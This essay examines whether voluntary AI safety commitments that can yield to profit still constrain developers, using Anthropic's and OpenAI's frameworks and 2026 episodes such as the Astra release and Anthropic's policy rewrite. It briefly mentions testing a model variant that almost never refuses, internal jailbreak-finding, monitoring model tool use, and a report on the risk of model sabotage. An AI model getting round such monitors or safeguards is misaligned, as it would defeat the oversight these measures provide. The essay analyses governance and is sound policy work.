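# Can safety commitments that yield to profit still constrain what companies do?

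## What it means for a safety commitment to yield to profit

Companies that build advanced AI publish safety commitments, which are promises about which dangerous abilities they will look for in their models, what protections they will put in place before a release, and when they will hold a model back. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed that December. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated, twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, so the company that made them can change them, and it often stands to make money by releasing sooner. Can a promise that gives way when enough money is at stake still change what the company does?

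Suppose a company has finished a model that would earn $100 million a month. A year ago it promised not to release any model this capable in biology until a filter could reliably stop users from getting help with weapons. The filter needs three more months. Unless an outsider has power over the release, the company alone decides what to do. It can wait and forgo $300 million, release now and break its promise, release now with a cheaper protection and argue that this is good enough, or publish a new version of the promise without the filter requirement.

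Something close to this happened at OpenAI in August 2026. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, a larger training run still on hold, and "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access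 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits on the model's hacking skills would also block some legitimate security work.

### From capability test to release decision

OpenAI was applying a frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which protections those capabilities require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because it contains the definition that OpenAI later applied to Astra.

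OpenAI first defines the severe harms it wants to prevent as those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harms: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. For each, it sets capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger protections. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention.

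Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way round the refusals. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring its users, restricting access and securing the files that contain it. The group then reviews the evidence that the safeguards work and makes a recommendation.

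A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees this process.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed much the same sequence, with an explicit rule that Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording had a similar effect in August 2026.

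In practice, the "then" half of a safety commitment tends to be looser than the "if" half. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ideally, under these criteria, if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must reach a corresponding level, or the company pauses. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for large steps such as a pause. The scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. But vague wording makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

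### Rank against profit, and the power to undo

When people call a commitment "binding" or "strict", they may mean that it outranks profit or that the company cannot get out of it.

A safety commitment's rank is the priority a company gives it when making decisions. A precedence commitment ranks above profit, so no commercial gain justifies breaking it. The company weighs any other commitment against revenue and market position, and the commitment yields if the commercial gain is large enough.

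Revocability concerns who else has a say. A soft commitment is one that its maker can break or revise at some cost, such as embarrassment or lost trust. A hard commitment is one that its maker cannot undo alone, because someone else can block or punish a breach. Put together, the two properties give four combinations:

| | Soft: the maker can undo it alone | Hard: someone else can block or punish a breach |
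|---|---|---|
| **Ranks above profit** | A value that the company holds absolutely but can repeal | A ban that a regulator enforces |
| **Weighed against profit** | A published goal | A legal duty with a fixed fine |

Anthropic's 2025 policy is an example of giving safety absolute precedence over profit. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a safeguard was late, two senior officers could approve a stopgap, provided it gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security against theft, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Commercial interests could influence only the choice among options that met the safety criteria. The policy mentioned customers only in a footnote, which said that Anthropic would pick whichever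 acceptable stopgap changed their experience least. The company could still abandon the promise, however, and it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

For published goals, the current version of the same policy will do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company undertakes to maintain a public roadmap of safety goals and to grade its own progress, while stating that these "are not hard commitments". It concedes that the work can cut across its commercial priorities. (Anthropic uses "hard" more loosely than the table does. Its 2025 promise was not hard in the table's sense either, since no outsider could block its repeal.)

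The fixed fine comes from a California law known as SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company cannot waive the fine, but it can treat it as a price, and for the company with the unfinished filter $1 million is about seven hours of revenue. The fine is only part of the breach cost, meaning everything a company loses by breaking or repealing a commitment, including trust, staff, customers and legal penalties. Because the company writes the framework, it also keeps a good deal of control over what the state can fine it for. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a separate Frontier Governance Framework setting out how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept its internal practices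 that go beyond the law in the Preparedness Framework.

For frontier models, bans enforced by a regulator are still mostly proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November 2026 for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company could not repeal such a rule, and losing revenue would not exempt it. But if the only penalty for defying the ban were a fixed fine, the ban would belong in the cell below.

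Any of the four can also come with conditions. A conditional commitment, such as a promise tied to a capability threshold, applies only if a stated condition holds. An escape clause lets a company suspend a commitment in stated circumstances. If those circumstances depend on what rival developers do, it is a competitor clause. Competitor clauses usually rest on an argument about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose.

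### What counts as a constraint

A commitment constrains a company if the company acts differently than it would have without the commitment. The commitment might change when a model is released, what safeguards it has, who gets access, or whether it is released at all. No one can observe what the company would have done otherwise, so we have to infer it. Counting kept and broken promises is a poor substitute for that inference.

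Suppose the company with the unfinished filter waits the three months and then releases the model with the filter working. If its largest customers would have refused to buy the model without a working filter, the company would have waited anyway, and the promise changed nothing. Companies also choose their own promises, so they can promise things they already expect to do.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the method was to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished on October 6, nearly three months early. The early finish has at least two possible explanations. The public deadline could have concentrated effort, which is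 what Anthropic says such goals are for, or the work could have been on course anyway, since Anthropic wrote at the outset that it had a technical path in mind and "moderate confidence" of success.

A delay that looks costly can mislead in the same way. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented the delay as voluntary and, as Ortutay reported, said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it. Nothing in that account suggests that a published threshold forced the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so it is not obvious that the delay hurt the company either. One day's share movement is weak evidence and does not measure revenue, but it is a reason to hesitate before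 counting every week of delay as a loss.

A company can break a safety promise and still have been constrained by it. Suppose that without the promise, the company would have released its model on January 1 with no filter. Because of the promise, its engineers began work a year before that date on a filter due on April 1. The company loses patience and releases the model on February 1, with a filter that catches most dangerous requests. It has broken its promise by two months, but it has also released a safer model a month later than it otherwise would have. A tally of kept and broken promises would count this as a failure, and would count the company that waited only because its customers insisted as a success. Repeal raises the same difficulty, because a promise withdrawn after two years may still have affected what the company did during those years.

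The Astra case is harder to interpret than either of these because OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was evidence that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold. The other was a security incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but not Astra. OpenAI paused some research work immediately after the incident, before it had reached its judgement about Astra, so the threshold cannot explain that pause. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring from training and evaluation runs to every use of the model with tools. This is better evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI, although the company might have tightened its monitoring after the incident even without a framework.

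Companies' own accounts are limited evidence that safety commitments constrain them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he is right, Anthropic may have made these sacrifices because of its mission, which it could have pursued without publishing any commitment.

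People disagree about which kinds of commitment in the table change what companies do. One view is that only precedence commitments do, because a company under enough pressure will find a gain that outweighs any commitment it has merely agreed to weigh against profit. Defenders of soft commitments reply that these also have a measurable effect, by making a breach expensive and by getting safety work started earlier. A third view is that rank hardly matters compared with who can enforce the commitment, since a company can repeal even an absolute promise when nobody else has a say.

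## The case that only commitments ranking above profit work

People who think only commitments ranking above profit work argue that a company no longer treats a promise as a promise once it checks whether it is still worth keeping. No single writer defends this view in full. The theory comes from philosophers and economists who were not thinking about AI, and the sharpest criticism of commitments that yield to profit comes from people who objected when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Some of those critics accept only part of the case.

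### What a promise rules out

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave this complaint a theoretical basis in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). People ordinarily decide what to do by weighing the reasons on each side. Raz argued that some reasons exclude other reasons from that weighing. He called these exclusionary reasons, and promises supply them. He imagined a father, Colin, who has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. Colin is considering an expensive school, but if he pays for it, he cannot afford to leave his job and write the book he badly wants to write. The book would normally be a good reason to choose a cheaper school, but because of the promise he must not act on it.

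The company with the unfinished filter might wait three months because it disregards the $300 million, as Colin should disregard his book. It might instead wait because it expects a scandal to cost slightly more than $300 million, in which case it would release the model if $400 million were at stake. On Raz's account, the company keeps its promise only if it disregards the money.

A commitment can exclude profit as a reason and still allow other reasons to count. Raz gave exclusionary reasons a limited scope, so a promise to meet a friend for lunch can rule out staying at home with a book without ruling out stopping to help at an accident. Similarly, a company could disregard revenue and still consider the patients who would benefit from an earlier release. This makes precedence commitments less extreme than they sound, but it also leaves a loophole, because a company can usually describe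 a commercial reason as a benefit to somebody.

This is a persuasive account of promising, but a promise can still change what a company does even if the company weighs it against profit. Suppose breaking the promise would cost $350 million and keeping it means a delay that costs $300 million. The company will wait, but without the promise it would have gone ahead.

Anthropic's critics also don't treat promises quite as Raz did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a response to the February rewrite, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its old commitments "purely because they said so" if the resulting pause made no sense. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable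 for breaking its word.

### Plans that look worse when the day comes

Economists reach a similar conclusion without any theory of what promises are. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan can stop being the best by the time it has to be carried out, even if nobody has learned anything new. They called this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees to protect houses there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they are up, so they build on the flood plain anyway, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

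A safety promise can have the same problem. Suppose the company with the unfinished filter gained $500 million from its promise in the year before the model was ready, because good researchers joined for less pay and legislators left it alone. Keeping the promise costs $300 million, so making and keeping it leaves the company $200 million ahead. But by the time the model is finished, the company already has the $500 million, so it will break the promise if doing so costs less than $300 million. Researchers and legislators who foresee this won't reward the company for the promise, and it misses out on the $200 million it could have gained if it had been unable to change its mind.

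Thomas Schelling had already described the remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is to give up that freedom on purpose. In one example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but the kidnapper cannot believe him because the victim will have good reason to talk once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim give the kidnapper material for blackmail by confessing a shameful secret or doing something shameful in front of him.

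Habryka made a similar argument against Anthropic's original policy. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had earlier insisted that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. Habryka replied that it left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came. If they did not, he said, they would rewrite the policy. He thought Anthropic should have described it as an internal document, published for transparency, with no promise about the future. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger maintains that he only said what the conditions were and never said they would not change.

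Mowshowitz reads the rewrite as containing "no commitments, only statements of intent", which leaves outsiders to choose whether to trust Anthropic's leaders to decide well. But he also thinks Anthropic's history shows that "softly binding commitments", together with a record of treating breaches as serious, were very good for safety. He regrets losing them, which he would have no reason to do if he believed that only commitments ranking above profit work.

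Mowshowitz also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at important cost. Eight months later, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its latest training by at least six weeks. People can argue about whether six weeks is extended and whether the cost was important. But Anthropic no longer had a commitment to pause, so even if the episode counts against Mowshowitz's low expectations of the company, it is not evidence that promises work.

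Schelling, Kydland and Prescott, and Habryka all ask whether the maker of a promise can undo it, and none of their arguments requires the promise to outrank profit. The victim's secret works because talking would now do the victim too much harm. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that governments would find slow and difficult to change, and suggested a two-year delay before new ones took effect. The case for ranking safety above profit needs the further premise that leaders who really do ignore revenue on safety questions face no temptation, and so do not need to bind themselves. That may be true of some leaders, but outsiders cannot see it, and the $500 million depends on what outsiders believe.

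### Danger and revenue rise together

The abilities that trigger safety commitments are often the ones customers want. A model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended software is useful to attackers, but also to companies that want to fix their software first. A model that speeds up AI research could be very dangerous, but it would also help its owner pull ahead of competitors.

A company that weighs a safety promise against profit is more likely to break it when more money is at stake. Suppose that breaking the promise would cost $400 million and keeping it would delay a model by three months. If the model would earn $100 million a month, the delay would cost $300 million and the company would keep the promise. If the model would earn $500 million a month, the delay would cost $1.5 billion and the company would break it. If the more lucrative model is also the more dangerous one, the company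 would break the promise in the case where it matters more.

The sums at stake have grown very large. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Money is not the only pressure, though. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that its staff understand the risks well and are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). He traced this to a theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Such a theory can weaken a commitment even if nobody is greedy, because people who believe it see falling behind as a safety problem that gets worse as the next model gets more powerful. Mowshowitz fears that people will use it to justify going ahead at almost any level of risk whenever stopping would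 be expensive.

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you would do it more safely than others. But he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make racing look necessary, and he argues that Anthropic's leaders have not done so.

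The argument from rising stakes rests on an unsupported assumption that the penalty for breaking a commitment stays the same as revenue grows. A company that breaks its word over a more dangerous model may face angrier staff, customers and governments. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, defending Anthropic's record in October 2026, said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. Commercial pressure evidently does not always win, but one delay does not show whether it would win when the stakes are higher.

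### What people gave in return

Anthropic's policy affected other people's decisions as well as its own. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to stop him steering towards the Sirens. Some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, another member of the same community, who says that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When that reassurance no longer held, the scaling policy took its place.

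People outside this circle understood the policy similarly. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of a research institute that studies the industry, described it as a pledge that if Anthropic's models outran its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". After the rewrite, Anthropic still cited the policy as one of its safeguards when it answered Coxon's criticisms in September 2026. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development.

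Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, is not convinced that many people relied on the old pledge. He has said that he expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. Anthropic had also reserved the right from the start to revise the policy. That answers the charge that it broke the letter of the document, but it does little to answer someone whose doubts Anthropic's staff had dismissed.

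People's reliance on the promise bears on whether it constrained anyone, as well as on whether breaking it was wrong. Mowshowitz describes the policy as a de facto compromise, in which people who might have demanded a halt accepted development now in exchange for a trigger that would stop it later. Habryka's rough guess is that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went into plans built on such commitments and the tests that would trigger them. If these people would otherwise have pushed for regulation and succeeded, then a promise that yields to profit did harm by taking the place of something stronger. That assumes a lot, though. Karnofsky thinks the political will for a slowdown was never there, in which case the promise had little to displace.

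### "Not a safe AI company"

The complaint about exploiting safety promises reached a much wider public on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

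Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers gave three reasons. They said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Some of these charges are stronger than others. Nobody disputes that Anthropic dropped the commitments, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is hard to accept. Anthropic published the new policy, and Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, thanked it for announcing the retreat in advance. On lobbying, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, examined a leaked draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Washington. He found it much weaker than a rival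 bill and thought it read as if business interests had won out over safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the rival in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing.

Anthropic answered its critics that month through a spokesperson quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had tried to prove that caution and commercial success can go together, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and that it remained true to that vision. This reply defends the opposite view, that safety does not need to rank above profit. If companies compete on safety, it works through profit by bringing in customers and staff. The reply does not explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

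The signatories include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, and the philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, who have written together on why promises bind. We cannot tell from their signatures which of the arguments above they accept. Hart's best-known work emphasises who has the right to decide in situations a contract does not cover, which is closer to the view that enforcement matters most.

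### A precedence rule in writing

OpenAI now has a clearer written rule than Anthropic does on whether safety or profit takes precedence. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the corporation. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, could have contested the change but allowed it on conditions.

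Delaware law ordinarily requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Jennings's terms, OpenAI's directors must decide safety and security issues by considering only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests. This rule is nearly the same as Colin's promise, with the stockholders in place of the book. California's agreement contains a similar term. Jennings's terms also let a safety committee of the nonprofit stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

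The rule has two weaknesses. It applies only once someone decides that a question is about safety, and a launch date can easily look like a product decision. The mission is also broad enough for directors to consider revenue while following it. A director who believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals can favour an early release because the revenue pays for staying ahead. The director can therefore ignore the stockholders' interests, as the rule requires, and still reach the decision the stockholders would have wanted.

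After a year, no release is publicly known to have changed because of these terms, so supporters of precedence have no example to cite. When OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026, it cited a threshold in its own Preparedness Framework and a security incident. Boards deliberate in private, so the rule may have had effects that outsiders haven't heard about. Staff may also prepare for a release more carefully when they know a committee can stop it.

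### Repealing the top-ranked value

The main objection to this view is that a company can repeal a value it ranks first as easily as one it ranks fifth. Under the operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit arm, the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" on every subject, not only safety. The restructuring replaced this with a narrower rule. Anthropic's 2025 policy kept commercial interests out of the judgement of whether a safeguard was good enough, and Anthropic rewrote that too.

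One answer is that ranking safety above profit at least makes it visible when a company backs down. A company that has agreed only to weigh safety against revenue can release a model and claim it did so, and no outsider can prove otherwise. Anthropic had to publish a new policy to back down, and Mowshowitz notes that almost all mainstream coverage presented this as walking back its core safety promises. But bad publicity is a penalty for breaking a commitment. If commitments that rank above profit work through that penalty, they are a well-designed kind of soft commitment, which means soft commitments can have some effect.

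A better reply is that a commitment that really ranks above profit also limits when the company can withdraw it. If the company may not break the promise to protect revenue, it may not withdraw it for that reason either. Colin has not kept his word if he tells his wife, on the day the school fees fall due, that he has changed his mind about paying them. The company with the unfinished filter could still drop the requirement if tests showed that the filter was useless, but not because waiting three months had turned out to be expensive.

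Anthropic's rewrite shows how difficult this test is to apply. By Mowshowitz's account, the company argued that, given the competition, blindly following its pledge would not make the world safer, not that the pledge cost too much. That is a safety reason, and a promise that ruled out only profit as a reason for dropping it would permit it. A company that wanted the revenue would give the same reason, and sincere executives who own shares may be unable to tell which motive is driving them. For the reply to succeed, somebody other than the company has to judge why it wants to be free of its promise. The attorneys general could perhaps do this at OpenAI, but Anthropic judged its own reasons in February 2026.

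## The case that revisable commitments still change behaviour

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks the old version changed what the company did, though he never counted on it to produce a long pause. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. He published his defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), on the day of the rewrite, writing for himself rather than the company.

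He says he and METR hoped that published policies would push companies to work urgently on protections, give governments tested practices to write into law, and build agreement about the risks. He argues that none of this requires an unbreakable promise. In his view, a company will build protections sooner if it would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it has publicly tied to safety.

### Weighing risk against "business pain"

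Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, but thinks a company that weighs them will reduce risk more than one that refuses to.

Suppose the company with the unfinished filter has promised one that would stop 99% of dangerous requests, but finishing it would take three more months and cost $300 million. A simpler filter would stop 90%, take two weeks and cost about $50 million. The last nine percentage points would therefore cost about $250 million, and the company might reduce risk more by spending that money on security against theft. If it ranks its promise above profit, it may not compare the two uses of the money.

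In Karnofsky's view, a burdensome rule that does little for safety also damages later safety work. It takes up the time of the people who care most about safety. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable look for ways to meet its letter and not its spirit, and some come to dislike safety work altogether. A company could avoid this by choosing the right rules at the start, but he has found that harder than he expected because AI changes so fast. A rigid commitment makes bad decisions harder later if the company predicted well when writing it, but otherwise it gets in the way of good ones.

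One problem with this approach is that the cost of a delay is much easier to estimate than the benefit. Nobody can say confidently how far a filter lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so someone who wants an early release can justify it by lowering that estimate. The approach also sets no minimum level of safety. A company could adopt every cheap protection, get excellent value for money, and still release a model that is too dangerous. Karnofsky accepts something close to this, since he doubts that any voluntary policy, strict or flexible, can keep the risks low.

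### What a published goal does inside a company

For a filter to work, many people besides the engineers who build it have to fit it into the product, keep it fast, deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, decide who deserves an exemption, and get partners who offer the model on their own platforms to run it too. These people have different managers and priorities. If only some of them cooperate, the filter will let through requests it should block.

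Karnofsky thinks a published goal solves much of this problem. Everyone knows that leadership backs the goal, and knows that everyone else knows, so anyone who delays the work can expect an argument and perhaps a call to someone senior. He attributes most of the old policy's influence to this, and his main example is the jailbreak protections of May 2025. He expects the new goals to work the same way, because if staff miss one, "leadership will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this".

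Public reporting adds to the pressure. Anthropic published a report on its protections in 2025, and Karnofsky says that since then people have often objected to a proposed change because they would have to explain it in the next update. They could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

Karnofsky has concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running, where he gets a faster time by chasing his personal record than by chasing the world record. As staff understood the old policy, it would eventually have required Anthropic to protect its models against hackers working for governments. The company's leaders thought a model might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development or nearly pausing it, possibly for years. He says that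 the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Teams could gamble on long shots, or improve security a little at a time and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. This is to be expected, since a team that will miss a target whatever it does has no reason to work harder because of it.

But somebody has to decide what is achievable. When Anthropic drew up its new goals, it asked whether the people who would do the work thought it was doable. They know the work best, but they also have a reason to aim low.

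Karnofsky's regrets about the old policy are in some ways better evidence that it constrained Anthropic than the successes he describes. He says the policy concentrated security work on preventing theft of model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Anthropic might have built good filters without the policy, because customers or governments wanted them. It is less likely to have chosen these security priorities without it, since even a defender of the policy now doubts them.

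Even if Karnofsky is right about Anthropic, the same document might do little at another company. He says these policies work mostly through people inside the company who take them seriously. If a company made a strict promise only to look good, he would expect the promise to change little and the company to abandon it once it became costly.

He also rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He would like future revisions to face some friction, but less than that one did, and so far they have faced less. Anthropic (2026) lists three further revisions between April 2 and May 26, 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Making the policy easier to revise also makes it easier to strengthen, as when one of these revisions allowed the Long-Term Benefit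 Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, to request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments.

### Pressure to find a model safe

Karnofsky also argues that strict rules can distort the judgements they depend on. Two thresholds in Anthropic's old policy worried him, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced government develop weapons of mass destruction and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked these abilities and that protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure.

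If he is right, a strict rule can achieve less than a mild one. Suppose a model is dangerous. Under a strict rule, reporting the danger triggers a two-year pause, and staff feel so much pressure that they report it only one time in ten. Under a mild rule, reporting it triggers three months of extra work on protections, and they report it nine times in ten. The strict rule then produces an average delay of 2.4 months and the mild rule 2.7. But if staff under the strict rule reported the danger even two times in ten, the average delay would be 4.8 months. The argument therefore works only if pressure severely distorts judgement. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's calls were reasonable, so his case rests on what would have happened as models got closer to the thresholds.

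Outsiders can check whether the conditions for distortion existed, but only the people involved can know whether anyone distorted an answer. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, a new model, had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Staff were therefore making a judgement call on a question in which their employer had a stake. In Anthropic's favour, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which included some of what it would have had to report if the model had crossed the threshold.

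In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the commenter aysja drew the opposite lesson from his account. If the prospect of a pause creates pressure to misrepresent the risk, aysja argued, people should doubt whether Anthropic can govern itself at all. In aysja's view, the rewrite relieves that pressure by removing the consequence, but the conflict between safety and commercial success remains and will grow. Karnofsky replied that he meant the psychological pressure people feel when they would have to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He does not think feeling it implies a failure of governance.

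A tester who distorts a result because she fears the consequences misleads the company as badly as one whose boss told her to. The usual remedy is to give the decision to someone who would not suffer those consequences. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but did not want to require it soon. He points out that an unfair reviewer could do a lot of damage, that almost nobody has experience of such reviews, and that many candidates have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff.

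### The grey zone

The old policy worked best if there was a recognisable moment when a model became dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one. There may be a very large gap, which he calls the grey zone, between the point where a company can no longer show that the risk is low and the point where it can convince others that the risk is high.

Anthropic (2026) gave biology as an example when it announced the rewrite. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such a study ends.

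How to act in uncertain cases depends a good deal on how burdensome caution would be. When caution meant adding filters and tightening security, Anthropic treated these cases as dangerous and found the expense reasonable. Karnofsky thinks a pause on the same evidence would backfire because the company couldn't show why it was stopping. He expects that it would "look deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals gained. He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them, but he has very little confidence that he could define them well enough for Anthropic to promise a pause in advance.

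The same uncertainty is a reason for more caution, aysja argues. If nobody can measure the risk well, no company knows which models are safe to build, yet Anthropic gave up red lines because they were hard to draw. Karnofsky answered that stricter commitments are not necessarily less reckless. He would see it differently if pausing were clearly the best way to reduce risk.

The grey zone of unclear results is a serious problem for a rule under which a company stops only when it has proof of danger. It is much less of a problem if the company must show that a model is safe, which is close to how Anthropic's 2025 policy treated thresholds. An unclear result then counts as a failure and the company waits, whereas a flexible policy lets it go ahead and leaves the public with more of the risk. Karnofsky is right that requiring evidence of safety could be very expensive for a company acting alone,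 but that is a separate issue from the difficulty of measurement, which does not settle whether the company or the public should bear the burden of uncertainty.

### GovAI's change of mind

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund work on AI policy at GovAI, a research organisation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), they say their first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied it.

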